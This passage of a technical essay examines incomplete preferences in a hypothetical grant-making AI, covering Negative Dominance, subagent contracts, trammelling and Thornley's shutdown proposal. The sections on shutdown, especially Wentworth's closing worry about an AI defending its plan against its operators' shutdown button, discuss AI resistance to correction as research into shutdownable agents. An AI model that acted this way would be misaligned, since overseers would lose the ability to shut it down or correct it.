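Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that two equally likely states have swapped outcomes, one a grant and the other nothing. The AI is therefore indifferent between A and B, B and C, and C and D, and so between A and D. Since A and D both give nothing in state 3, the AI can ignore that state. It is then choosing between H in state 1 with S in state 2, and S in state 1 with H in state 2. It must be indifferent between these, and therefore between L and R, so it should prefer L+ to R.

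This argument doesn't remove the preference gap between H and S, because the AI can judge that each grant is better than nothing without having a common scale for how much better.

### Negative Dominance

Preferring L+ to R doesn't settle how the AI should treat every gamble. Suppose it can fund a mixed grant that scores (4, 40), or toss a coin to choose between a health-leaning grant that scores (8, 20) and an animal-leaning grant that scores (2, 80). It has a preference gap between any two of these grants, but the coin toss has expected scores of (5, 50), which are higher than the mixed grant's scores on both theories.

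Lederman proposes a principle called Negative Dominance, under which an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some result of the first to some result of the second. The AI should then not prefer the toss to the mixed grant, because the toss will result in one of the two leaning grants, neither of which it prefers to the mixed grant, and it doesn't value coin tosses for their own sake. Lederman adds that if the AI could choose any of the three grants directly, it would be strange for the mixed grant to become impermissible when a toss replaced the other two.

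Negative Dominance is weaker than the idea behind the Never Worse Principle. It allows the AI to prefer L+ to R, because the AI prefers H+ to H, even though H+ and H occur in different states.

Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the Independence axiom if the agent values a gamble by its average score whenever only one score varies. In the table below, the results at each step are equally likely.

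| Step | Possible results | Compared with the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 40) | |
| 2 | (0, 40), (8, 40), (4, 0), (4, 80) | Indifferent |
| 3 | (0, 80), (8, 40), (8, 0), (4, 80) | Preferred |
| 4 | (2, 80), (8, 20) | Indifferent |

Step 2 combines two gambles, one in which only the human-centred score varies and one in which only the sentientist score varies. Each gamble averages (4, 40), so by Independence the AI is indifferent between the combination and the mixed grant. Step 3 improves two of the results. Step 4 replaces (0, 80) and (4, 80) with their average, and does the same for (8, 40) and (8, 0). By transitivity, the AI must prefer the toss in step 4 to the mixed grant. Lederman shows that the conflict also arises for agents that accept some trade-offs between scores, so softening the unanimity ranking does not avoid it.

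Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with an example in which one job offers $160,000 in pay and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values pay and holiday in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the sure package, because it exceeds the gamble's average in both respects. But they might not prefer it to either of the packages the gamble could yield.

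Lederman finds this kind of preference surprising because it depends on a feature of the whole gamble, and wants an explanation of why rationality would require it. One possible explanation is that the theories have an exchange rate, but a vague one. If *w* is the weight on the sentientist score, the toss is worth 5 + 50*w* and the mixed grant 4 + 40*w*, so the toss is better at every positive weight. The health-leaning grant beats the mixed grant only when *w* is below 0.2, and the animal-leaning grant does so only when *w* is above 0.05. The toss could therefore be definitely better than the mixed grant even though neither of the other two grants is. A pluralist who denies that there is any exchange rate can't use this explanation.

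The AI could instead give up Independence. Under Lederman's alternative theory, an agent values a gamble by its average only when it can rank all the gamble's possible results against one another. Lederman proves that this theory is consistent with both Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance. The AI would prefer L+ to R but have a preference gap between the toss and the mixed grant. However, it would no longer be indifferent between the mixed grant and the combined gamble in step 2, even though it is indifferent between the mixed grant and each half of that gamble. Lederman has not found a simple utility formula for such preferences.

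Negative Dominance can also support an argument against gaps. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) combine a weak version of it with the principle that one gamble is better overall than another if it gives some individuals unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good prospects. With modest further assumptions, these principles rule out many kinds of incompleteness in moral value and in what is good for a person.

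An AI that wants to keep its gap could accept the principle about individuals and reject Negative Dominance. It would then have a good reason to prefer some gambles to sure grants, because those gambles give people or animals better prospects. This reason is weaker when a gamble improves only two theories' average scores. Lederman notes that the idea of interests is much less appealing when applied to abstract dimensions of value, and the same is true of theories.

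### Ranking gambles by unanimous expected score

The simplest solution is for the AI to apply its unanimity ranking to expected scores, which is the committee rule from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem. This rule leaves the gap between H and S unchanged, because a sure grant is a gamble with one possible result. It also satisfies transitivity and Independence, and leads the AI to prefer L+ to R.

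The rule suits an AI whose theories already rank gambles by expected score. The AI has no reason to treat one theory's average differently just because another theory disagrees about the grants. But the rule violates Negative Dominance, so the AI must care about mixtures of outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. It prefers a coin toss between H and S, with expected scores of (5, 55), to the mixed grant, which scores (4, 40), although it prefers neither H nor S to that grant. Mixtures can also be preferable to plans when no single alternative is, and they make randomized contracts possible between agents with different priorities.

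Preferring the toss also creates a new version of the problem of choosing over time. Once the coin lands, the AI has a preference gap between the grant it won and the mixed grant, so its preferences permit it to switch. If it switches whichever way the coin lands, it always ends up with the mixed grant, (4, 40), although it preferred the toss at the start. DSM excludes this plan, but the AI must still remember why it chose the toss.

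## The case that agents will agree in advance to fill their gaps

An AI that filled its gaps before making any choices would have no lost options to remember. The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps have a reason to do this, because committing to a more complete ranking gets them better results by their existing standards. If they are right, a capable AI would not keep its preference gaps for long. They model the agent as a committee, as Wentworth had earlier done to defend such gaps.

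### A committee whose members have vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on its pizza but won't swap either for the other. Nobody can pump money out of this agent, because it never pays for a series of trades that returns it to the topping it started with. It behaves like a committee of two members, which Wentworth calls subagents, one caring only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Each subagent maximizes its own utility function and vetoes any swap that would lower its utility.

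If there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycle, some committee of this kind reproduces those preferences. The size of the smallest such committee is called the "order dimension" of the preferences. It is 2 for the grant-making AI, whose committee has one member for each moral theory. Wentworth left open whether the result extends to choices under uncertainty.

In this model, an agent with a gap in its preferences keeps what it has. The model fits systems whose behaviour depends on their history, such as some markets. At the same prices, a market may accept a trade when one trader holds most of the wealth and refuse it when another does. Economists say such a market has no "representative agent", because no single utility function describes what it will trade.

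*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. One of Thornley's reasons is that some choices have no obvious status quo. For example, if the AI receives new money and must award it to H or S, it can't decide by keeping what it already has. The two definitions also lead to different conclusions about how much an agent would gain by filling its gaps.

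### Why capable members would make a deal

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded Wentworth that a committee of capable members would stop using its vetoes. Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, distinguishes a system that nobody can pump resources out of from one that also never passes up a sure gain. Nobody can pump resources out of a committee with vetoes, but it can pass up sure gains.

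Suppose Alice and Bob form a market and receive two offers. One would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The other would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would neither gain nor lose anything. She could then give Bob one pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off.

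Soares argues that Alice and Bob could gain even without side payments. Suppose they will receive a single offer, which is equally likely to give Alice $1,000,000 and cost Bob $1 or to give Bob $1,000,000 and cost Alice $1. If they keep their vetoes, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer arrives, each can expect to gain about $500,000, although one of them will end up a dollar poorer.

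In the dialogue, Wentworth replies that such arguments won't make the pancreas and the thalamus start trading energy. Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up sure gains, but his claim is about intelligent agents that value the resources at stake, so bacteria and badly coordinated markets are weak evidence against it.

### The pizza contract

*Why Not Subagents?* develops the argument with two people who must share a pizza. John and David assign the toppings these utilities:

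| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David receive three offers, each to replace their current pizza with a randomly chosen one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they sometimes end up with mushroom because John refused anchovy, and sometimes with anchovy because David refused pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

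Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up the veto just described. They will now sometimes get anchovy instead of mushroom, and sometimes pepperoni instead of anchovy. If these two changes are equally common, they eat anchovy as often as before, but more pepperoni and less mushroom. They also now share a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

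The two changes may not be equally common. If offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni came up much more often, David would lose more anchovy than he gained. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize the contract. When John and David sign it, a random draw determines whether each of them gives up his veto, with the two probabilities set so that the expected amount of anchovy doesn't change. Such probabilities always exist if both kinds of offer can occur. If giving up both vetoes for certain would produce too much anchovy, they lower the probability that John gives up his, and if it would produce too little, they lower David's.

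Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if the agent prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between A and a third option C, or between B and C. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy fit this pattern, and so do H+, H and S. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract moves probability from a less preferred option to a more preferred one.

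If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function fits them. When an agent with such preferences ranks neither of two options against a third, it also doesn't rank them against each other. Its options therefore fall into strictly ranked groups, with no preferences within a group. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utility function. For example, if an AI's only options were H and S, giving both the same number would describe everything it does. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only utility maximizers are stable, because any other agent could improve its prospects by signing a further contract.

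This utility function only ranks options whose outcomes are certain, which limits the conclusion. An agent that maximizes expected utility must also satisfy conditions such as Independence, which the argument does not cover. When a commenter asked about this, Wentworth replied that he had not looked into violations of Independence in depth.

Another commenter pointed out that a randomized contract can still miss sure gains. Suppose offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni are three times as common as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy. To balance the two, David gives up his veto with a probability of only 1/3. So when one offer of each kind arrives in the right order, the pair fail to get from mushroom to pepperoni two times out of three. Wentworth answered that the contract need not be the best one available, because any contract that improves on the vetoes is enough to show that the original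 preferences were unstable.

### The contract in grants

The grant-making AI could gain in the same way. Suppose it faces 100 separate cases. In 50 of them it holds H and a partner offers S, and in the other 50 it holds S and a partner offers H+. The human-centred score gives it a reason to veto the first kind of swap, and the sentientist score a reason to veto the second.

| Vetoes removed | Final grants | Human-centred total | Sentientist total |
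|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 H, 50 S | 500 | 5,500 |
| Both | 50 S, 50 H+ | 550 | 5,550 |
| Human-centred only | 100 S | 0 | 10,000 |
| Sentientist only | 50 H, 50 H+ | 1,050 | 1,050 |

Removing both vetoes raises both totals by 50, and the calculation uses no exchange rate between the totals. But each total is higher if its own veto stays, whether or not the other veto is removed. Two separate parties would therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma and would need a binding contract or some other reason to trust each other. A single AI that chooses one policy for all 100 cases does not have this problem.

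If 70 cases started with H and 30 with S, removing both vetoes would cut the human-centred total from 700 to 330. The AI could instead accept every swap from S to H+ but only three in seven of the swaps from H to S. On average it would end with 40 H, 30 S and 30 H+. Each theory would score this 30 points higher than the result of keeping both vetoes.

Many different agreements can improve both totals, so the parties also have to choose one. In the original 100 cases, the AI could accept all the swaps from H to S and any number from 46 to 50 of the swaps from S to H+. Accepting 46 raises the human-centred total by 6 and the sentientist total by 406, while accepting 50 raises each by 50. Since the two scores have no common unit, the equal figures at 50 do not make that agreement fairer.

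Soares acknowledges that utility functions alone cannot settle such a question and that the parties need some idea of fairness. He suggests that each could receive a utility halfway between those of its best and worst deals. This rule gives the same answer however the scores are rescaled. Here it would mean 48 swaps, with gains of 28 and 228.

The gain is less clear if the AI will face only one of the 100 cases and doesn't yet know which. If it turns out to hold H, the contract gives it S, and if it turns out to hold S, the contract gives it H+. Either way, it has a preference gap between what it held and what the contract gives it. An AI that accepts the Never Worse Principle therefore need not prefer the contract. An AI that ranks gambles by stochastic dominance should prefer it, because an equal chance of S or H+ is better than an equal chance of S or H. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that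 the contract is an improvement depends on ranking gambles by stochastic dominance.

### Foresight without a contract

Under rules such as Caprice and DSM, an AI that foresees the offer of H+ already accepts S. In his reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that a contract then cannot shift any more probability from H to H+, so the gains come from replacing a short-sighted rule rather than from filling gaps.

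Thornley also thinks that missing a better outcome gives short-sighted agents no reason to revise their preferences, because they don't know what they missed. For example, an AI might keep H without realising that S would have led to H+. He compares this AI to someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket, not knowing that it would have won.

The 100 cases are harder to answer this way, because no single case contains both swaps. An AI that applied Caprice separately to each case could refuse every swap and end with the totals of 500 and 5,500. To get the gain, it must choose one plan for all the cases. It would rule out refusing every swap, because accepting them all scores higher on both theories. It could do so without settling how to choose between H and S in any other situation.

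Choosing at random would recover only part of the gain. If the AI tossed a coin over each swap, it would end up with an average of 25 H, 50 S and 25 H+, for totals of 525 and 5,525, halfway between the totals from refusing every swap and accepting every swap. An agent with gaps in Thornley's sense therefore loses less than a committee with vetoes, but it still needs to plan across cases to get the full gain.

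Wentworth and Lorell's caveats narrow the disagreement. They note that a committee might accept a topping it likes less to trade it later. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizza for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth having, but it loses this value as the time to trade runs out. They therefore suggest that the committee may need to commit to a policy that responds to time and new information instead of a fixed ranking. DSM is also a policy that responds to what becomes available, and it leaves the agent's gaps in place.

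### Two opposite money pumps

Wentworth and Lorell's argument could still apply if a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley replies that even then, filling a gap may not make dominated results less likely. In his example, the agent will face one of two money pumps, each with a probability of 0.5. With the grants in place of his letters, they work like this:

| Money pump | If the AI first chooses H | If the AI first chooses S |
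|---|---|---|
| S leads to an offer of H+ | Ends with H, could have had H+ | Ends with S or H+ |
| H leads to an offer of S+ | Ends with H or S+ | Ends with S, could have had S+ |

If the AI first chooses H with probability *p*, its chance of a dominated result is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

The designer can make the AI always choose H or always choose S, but this changes only *p*, which doesn't affect the total. If the first pump has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, committing the AI to S lowers the chance of a dominated result to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer would have to give the AI foresight, and an AI with foresight can avoid dominated results without filling the gap. An AI committed to S also never gets S+ in the second pump, so its new prospects are not clearly better overall.

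Thornley says that it makes no difference here whether the AI keeps what it has or chooses at random, but his calculation assumes that the AI is equally likely to choose H in both pumps. If it instead starts the first pump with H and the second with S, and keeps what it has, it gets a dominated result every time. Committing it to S would halve the probability of a dominated result, and committing it to take H+ over S as well would turn H into H+ in the first pump while leaving the second result unchanged. So the example counts against the contract if the AI chooses at random, but the contract can still help an AI that keeps what it has.

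Thornley adds that even an agent with complete preferences should not always choose the option that makes a dominated result less likely. Suppose that giving up A for a worse option, A−, leads to an offer of A+ 60% of the time and to no further offer 40% of the time. Always choosing A− makes a dominated result less likely than always keeping A. But if A− is much worse than A, and A+ is only a little better than A, the agent should keep A.

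### Offers that nobody can foresee

Wentworth replies that an agent following Caprice must know which trades will become available, and that foresight doesn't guarantee this. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they may have a good model of the future and still not know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. He thinks small decision trees are a poor model of real environments and that rules like Caprice rely on their simplicity.

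Thornley extends the rule to uncertain series of trades by having the agent treat them as gambles. Suppose the AI holds H and thinks there is a 50% chance that accepting S will lead to an offer of H+. If it would take H+ with probability *p* when offered, accepting S gives it H+ with probability 0.5*p* and S with probability 1 − 0.5*p*. If *p* = 1, the expected scores are (5.5, 55.5). The AI has a gap between this gamble and H, which scores (10, 10), so neither accepting nor refusing is dominated. If it preferred one of the two, it would choose that one.

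This answers the objection that Caprice cannot handle uncertainty. In larger decision trees, the AI can predict what it would do at each later point and work out which gamble each of its present options amounts to. It may get some probabilities wrong or overlook an offer, but Thornley argues that an unnoticed loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

The result depends on when the AI makes its plan. If it plans before learning whether it will hold H or S, it can see that accepting both kinds of swap gives better expected scores than refusing both. If it starts planning only once it holds H, this comparison is no longer relevant, and it may refuse S. An AI that plans early needs to stick to its plan, as Petersen's condition (b) requires. Thornley thinks that sticking to a plan is enough to remove the reason for filling gaps in advance, and that developers need only train an AI to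 do it, whether or not it is rational in a philosopher's sense.

### Who would fill the gaps?

John and David look ahead only when they sign their contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this foresight could come from outside the agent. A designer could choose the preferences beforehand, or the optimization could come from evolution or from stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's parameters during training to improve its performance.

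Thornley's replies don't refute this part of the argument. A training process can penalise an AI for missing H+ even if the AI never notices the loss, and the AI could do better by acting on a complete ranking or by learning foresight. One commenter found it odd to imagine training that optimized an agent to avoid dominated strategies but not to look ahead, since looking ahead seems to help in so many situations. Which of the two an AI learns will depend on the training, and Thornley acknowledged that gradient descent might make gaps hard to preserve. He also pointed out that the designers are far-sighted too, and may choose to give an AI gaps.

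The argument also assumes that the necessary trades will be offered. In a commenter's example, one castaway may be rescued while the other dies. A contract that traded one life away now for a better result later would fail, because nobody can reverse a death. Another commenter replied that some trades simply have a probability of zero, and Wentworth agreed that the argument then weakens, leaving the agent indifferent between its original preferences and the completion. Many grants are also irreversible, since no partner can swap the result for H+ once the AI has spent its money on S and the work is done.

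### Indifference to being completed

Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent had no reason either to fill its gaps or to keep them. Thornley accepted that this "indifference to completing preferences" remained a problem. He returned to it in *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024), a later proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down. There he explains that an agent usually has a reason to protect its strict preferences, because a future version without them might choose things it now ranks lower. It has no such reason to protect its gaps, because a future version that always chose S over H would never do anything that the present version ranks below an available alternative.

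Suppose an engineer offers the AI a choice of two updates, each installing one of the completions described earlier. One ranks even S− above H+, and the other ranks even H− above S+. The AI's preferences among the six grants give it no reason to object to either update, although they would lead to opposite decisions whenever it had to choose between H and S.

A small reward could give the AI a positive reason to accept an update. Suppose it currently tosses a coin between H and S. The engineer offers to toss a coin once, give the AI a fixed preference for whichever kind of grant wins, and slightly increase the budget. Accepting would give the AI an equal chance of H+ or S+ instead of H or S, raising the expected scores from (5, 55) to (5.5, 60.5). If it ranks gambles by unanimous expected score, it should accept.

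Thornley suggests that the resources needed to fill gaps could instead deter an agent from filling them. In his shutdown proposal, the agent's gaps lie between futures in which shutdown comes at different times. Filling them would use up at least some resources and bring no benefit for any given time of shutdown, so the agent should prefer to leave them alone. Thornley's later paper supports this reasoning with a general principle that an agent with no preference between several outcomes should not sacrifice anything to make some of them more likely. For example, someone with no favourite among the ice creams on a prize wheel would not bribe the seller to bias the spin.

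The grant-making AI can't rely on Thornley's principle if it ranks gambles by unanimous expected score. Suppose an update would make both grants worse and replace the AI's coin toss between H and S with a 10% chance of H− and a 90% chance of S−. Under Thornley's principle, the AI would keep the coin toss because both grants are worse after the update. But the update changes the expected scores from (5, 55) to (0.9, 81.9). The sentientist score rises because S− is much more likely than S was, while the other score falls, so the AI has a preference gap between the update and the coin toss. It may therefore accept worse grants to have its gap filled. To rule this out, it would need Thornley's principle as an additional preference about gambles, which would conflict with treating it as a committee of two expected utility maximizers.

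### Whether moral theories can bargain

John and David are people, and each loses something when the other gets his way. The same need not be true of a human-centred theory and a sentientist theory inside one AI. Wentworth's result about committees shows that one can describe the AI's preferences with two vetoes, but not that the AI contains two parties that want things, can make offers or would keep a contract.

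Agreement is in some ways easier within a single AI than between separate parties. One commenter cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that buyers and sellers who keep their valuations private cannot always trade efficiently. Contracts can also be expensive, and people with different beliefs about future offers may not find terms that both accept. These obstacles mostly disappear for a single AI, because it can read both of its scores and has one set of beliefs.

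But it is less clear what the agreement should be. The theorem about sets of utility functions implies that adding a compromise between the two theories as a third member would change none of the AI's preferences. It could still change the outcome of a negotiation that gave each member a fair share, so the AI's preferences don't determine which members take part. Side payments are also harder to arrange because a theory has no goods to hand over, although the AI could give one theory's priorities a larger share of a future budget.

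There may also be moral objections to terms that a bargainer would accept. Removing both vetoes in the 100 cases raises the human-centred total from 500 to 550, but the 50 groups of people who lose H may not be the same as the 50 who gain H+. This is an improvement under a theory that adds up benefits to people, but it may not be under one based on what the AI owes to each person, because the people who lose their grant get nothing in return. An AI that takes the second kind of theory seriously could understand the contract, foresee all the offers and still have a moral reason not to sign.

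## Trammelling: whether earlier choices narrow later ones

Under DSM, the AI refuses H− after giving up H, so its past choices already settle some decisions that its preferences leave open. If they settled enough of these decisions, the AI would act as though it ranked every pair of grants, even if it never signed a contract to fill the gaps in its preferences.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen defines trammelling as what happens when an agent's own repeated choices shrink the set of options it is permitted to choose. Petersen's Trammelling Concern is that agents that have gaps in their preferences and follow DSM will, in certain sequences of choices or after enough varied choices, come to behave like agents that have complete preferences and always choose optimally. Thornley's plan for AI systems that accept shutdown would then fail, because it depends on the gaps lasting.

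Whether trammelling happens depends on how much the AI knows about its decision tree. It may know the whole tree, assign a probability to each tree it might face, or fail to consider some branches. An overlooked branch may lead to outcomes that were available anyway or to new ones.

| What the AI knows | Does trammelling occur, on Petersen's account? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tree, with or without chance events | No | Conceptual argument |
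| A probability for each possible tree | No | Equivalent to a known tree with chance events |
| Not every branch, but surprises bring no new outcomes | No, if there are no chance events | Proposition 7 |
| Not every branch, and surprises bring new outcomes | Sometimes, within limits, if there are no chance events | Propositions 8 and 9, Corollary 2 |
| Not every branch, and there are chance events | Left for later work | None |

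### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

Petersen's argument about known trees uses Bradley's distinction between what is permissible, what is mandatory, and what the agent actually chooses. An option is permissible if the choice rule allows it, and mandatory if the rule allows nothing else. When the AI has a gap between H and S, both are permissible and neither is mandatory, but it still has to pick one.

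Petersen and Eric Chen argue that picking S does not make S mandatory. Suppose the AI awards its one grant to S today but can reconsider tomorrow. Every plan ends in H or S, and DSM restricts only where a plan may end, so the AI may keep S or switch to H.

The souring tree looks more troubling. Once the AI has swapped H for S, it must refuse H−, and an observer can predict this by treating the AI as if it preferred S to H−. Petersen accepts the prediction but denies that the AI's options have narrowed. H− was impermissible before the AI made any choice, because H was available and the AI prefers H to H−.

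Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Both are five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can tell which one it will reach, but this doesn't show that it prefers that one, because it picked a direction arbitrarily and is now following its plan.

When an AI finishes one series of choices and then faces another, Petersen treats the new choices as a continuation of the same decision tree. If the AI had assigned a probability to them, its original plan already covered them, because a plan specifies a response to every event the AI has considered. In that case, any narrowing of later choices was part of the initial choice between plans.

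This argument is conceptual, and Petersen invites sceptical readers to judge it as such. As a fallback, Petersen notes that the formal results about surprises carry over. Whenever an agent avoids trammelling despite a surprise, an agent that knew the whole decision tree and followed DSM would avoid it too.

The argument succeeds if we accept Petersen's definition, but it depends heavily on that definition. In a known tree, the AI identifies all the permissible results at the first node, and DSM later removes one only if the AI's own choices have made it unreachable. Most of the later dispute is about whether this is the right thing to measure.

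### An offer the AI did not foresee

The argument fails when the AI has never considered some of its future choices. Decision theorists call the discovery of such possibilities awareness growth. It differs from learning how a chance event turned out, because the agent had assigned no probability to the possibility and had no plan for it. Piermont, an economist who studies unawareness, argues that it produces distinctive patterns of preference that no model based on uncertainty can capture, however complex.

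Suppose the AI must choose between H and S on Monday and believes that no further choices will follow. It picks S. On Tuesday the partner unexpectedly offers to swap S for H−.

If the AI considers only Tuesday's options, it has a gap between S and H− and may take either. But accepting would leave it with H− when it could have had H. To avoid that loss it must refuse, so it will reliably keep S in any choice like this one. Petersen agrees that this is trammelling. In the known tree the AI had ruled out H− from the start, but here it didn't compare H− with anything until after it gave up H.

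The effect applies only to offers worse than something the AI passed over. The table below shows how an AI that passed over H and now holds S may respond to different surprise offers. The mixed grant is an extra example.

| Surprise offer | Scores | If the AI ignores H | If the AI remembers H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, available again | (10, 10) | Accept or refuse | Accept or refuse |
| H+ | (11, 11) | Accept or refuse | Accept or refuse |
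| Mixed grant | (5, 50) | Accept or refuse | Accept or refuse |
| H− | (9, 9) | Accept or refuse | Refuse |
| S+ | (0, 110) | Accept | Accept |

Petersen says that if the AI had known the offer might come, it would have ruled out H− in advance. With these grants, that is true only if the AI thought the offer was almost certain. If the AI gave the offer probability *p*, a plan to pick S and then take H− if possible has expected scores of (9*p*, 100 − 91*p*). H beats this plan on both theories only when *p* is at least 90/91 (about 98.9%). At lower probabilities, DSM permits the plan unless the AI can randomize its first choice.

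So, oddly, an AI that gave the offer a 50% chance may accept H−, but one that never thought of the offer must refuse H− to avoid the loss. The surprised AI is under the stricter rule because it judges H− as a result it could now have for certain, instead of as one part of a gamble.

### Global-DSM

Petersen extends DSM to cover surprises. The extended rule, Global-DSM, uses a combined tree, made by attaching the newly discovered branches to the point the AI has reached in the original one. A plan is permissible after the surprise if and only if:

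- (i) it is strongly maximal among the plans now available, and
- (ii) no other plan that meets condition (i) was more choiceworthy at the start of the combined tree.

On Tuesday, keeping S and taking H− both meet condition (i). At the start of the combined tree, which contains H, S and H−, S is acceptable and H− is not, so condition (ii) excludes H−.

The rule excludes anything the AI might have discovered on a path it didn't take. If the AI had picked H on Monday, another surprise might have followed, but it can no longer reach that branch. Petersen leaves such branches out because including them would sometimes leave the rule with no answer, even for agents with complete preferences.

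Petersen also excuses losses that the agent can no longer avoid. An agent fails to be opportunistic after a surprise only if it ends with a result that is not strongly maximal in the combined tree when a strongly maximal one is still available. An agent that takes H− fails in this way because S was still available. An AI that picked H and then learned that S would have led to H+ has not failed, because it can no longer reach S or H+.

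This rule can still leave an agent with intransitive preferences without an acceptable option. Suppose an agent prefers S to some third grant T, and T to H, but has a gap between H and S. It picks H, then unexpectedly gets a chance to swap H for T. Neither keeping H nor swapping is acceptable in the combined tree, because the agent prefers T to H but has already passed over S, which it prefers to T. Every completion of these preferences ranks S above H, so an agent with transitive preferences would not have picked H. Petersen therefore assumes transitivity in most of what follows, and the grant-making AI's unanimity ranking satisfies it.

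The results below concern whether choice "remains arbitrary", by which Petersen means that the rule permits each of several options and requires none of them. These results are in the post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which refers readers to a later version only for precise statements of the other results.

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 7 | The agent follows DSM; no chance events; the surprise brings no new outcomes | Choice remains arbitrary between any two outcomes where it was arbitrary before, as long as both are available |
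| Proposition 8 | The agent follows Global-DSM naively; no chance events; transitive preferences; the available outcomes are all unranked against each other, and the agent prefers no other outcome to any of them | Choice is arbitrary among all the available outcomes |
| Proposition 9 | The agent follows Global-DSM naively; no chance events; preference and comparability are both transitive | There are at least as many outcomes between which choice is guaranteed to be arbitrary as there are comparability classes |
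| Corollary 2 | As for Proposition 9; *n* outcomes that are the best in their class are available | Choice is arbitrary between at least *n* outcomes |

Proposition 7 follows from Set Contraction, the principle that losing alternatives never makes a permissible option impermissible. If the AI picks S and then discovers that it can swap back to H, no option in the combined tree is better than either grant, so it may keep S or swap.

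In Proposition 8, the phrase "no other outcome" covers every outcome the agent has preferences about, including ones nobody has offered it. This is stricter than necessary, since an AI that passed over H for S may freely accept or refuse a surprise offer of H+, even if it can imagine a still better health grant. The condition guarantees that no possible history could have ruled out any of the options.

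A comparability class is a group of outcomes that the agent can rank against one another, ties included, but not against anything outside the group. The six grants form two classes, the health grants and the animal grants. Outcomes divide neatly into classes only when comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z.

The proof of Proposition 9 takes the best outcome from each class. The AI prefers no other outcome in that class to it and can't compare it with outcomes in other classes, so no past choice can rule it out. The AI can therefore always choose either H+ or S+ when both are available.

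### How much freedom the bound protects

Proposition 9 sets a minimum on how many outcomes survive trammelling, and that minimum rises with the number of comparability classes. With two classes, the minimum is only two outcomes. Petersen describes trammelling as "bounded above by the number of comparability classes", which is easy to misread as meaning that more classes allow more trammelling.

For the grant-making AI, this is a weak guarantee. Suppose it passes over H+ for one of the three animal grants, then receives a surprise offer to swap. Whichever animal grant it holds, it must refuse H and H−, because it could have had H+. It must therefore favour animals in six of its nine gaps, all except the three that involve H+. The AI still lacks a preference in all nine, but someone who saw only its responses to later offers of H and H− would reasonably conclude that it put animals first.

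Trammelling can also go the other way. If the AI passes over S+ for a health grant, it must later refuse to swap that health grant for S or S−. Its behaviour then depends on which grants it turned down earlier, a fact that is irrelevant under both moral theories.

The assumptions limit the guarantee further. A class may have no best outcome, since an animal grant can usually help one more animal. Proposition 9 then protects nothing in that class. Proposition 8 has the same weakness because it requires that the agent prefer no other outcome to the available options.

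Proposition 9 assumes transitive comparability, which is a restrictive condition. Suppose the AI can also consider a health grant that scores (100, 100). It prefers this grant to both H and S but still cannot compare H with S, so the outcomes no longer fall into separate classes and Proposition 9 does not apply. The same happens whenever the AI's gap is bounded. For example, with weights on the sentientist score between 0.05 and 0.5, the AI prefers an animal grant at (0, 220) to both H and S, which remain unranked. Proposition 9 therefore requires something like radical incomparability, under which no number of animals could ever decide the comparison. Proposition 8 does not need this assumption.

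Petersen's proofs assume that the agent's preferences already cover every outcome it might discover. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, instead models agents that revise both their utilities and their probabilities when they become aware of new outcomes or new states of the world. An AI that learned about a new kind of animal suffering might reconsider how it ranks its existing grants, which could create or remove preferential gaps in ways Petersen's propositions do not cover.

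The results rule out complete trammelling in the cases they cover. Petersen concludes that people who worry about it need to look at an agent's particular preferences and the choices it is likely to face, and ask whether gaps will disappear "in a way that matters".

### Whether the trammelling happens at the start

John Wentworth replied in the comments that Petersen had defined the problem away. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks one permissible plan when it starts running, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He wrote that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling". He thought that, by the same reasoning, an agent whose preferences gradually became complete would not count as trammelled, as long as nobody could predict which complete ranking it would end up with.

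Wentworth was thinking about shutdown, where an AI might have a preferential gap between futures in which someone presses the shutdown button and futures in which nobody does. If the AI picked a plan on which the button stays unpressed, then defended that plan against its operators, it would not help that the other plan had also been permissible. He wrote that, for this purpose, he cares about what the agent actually does.

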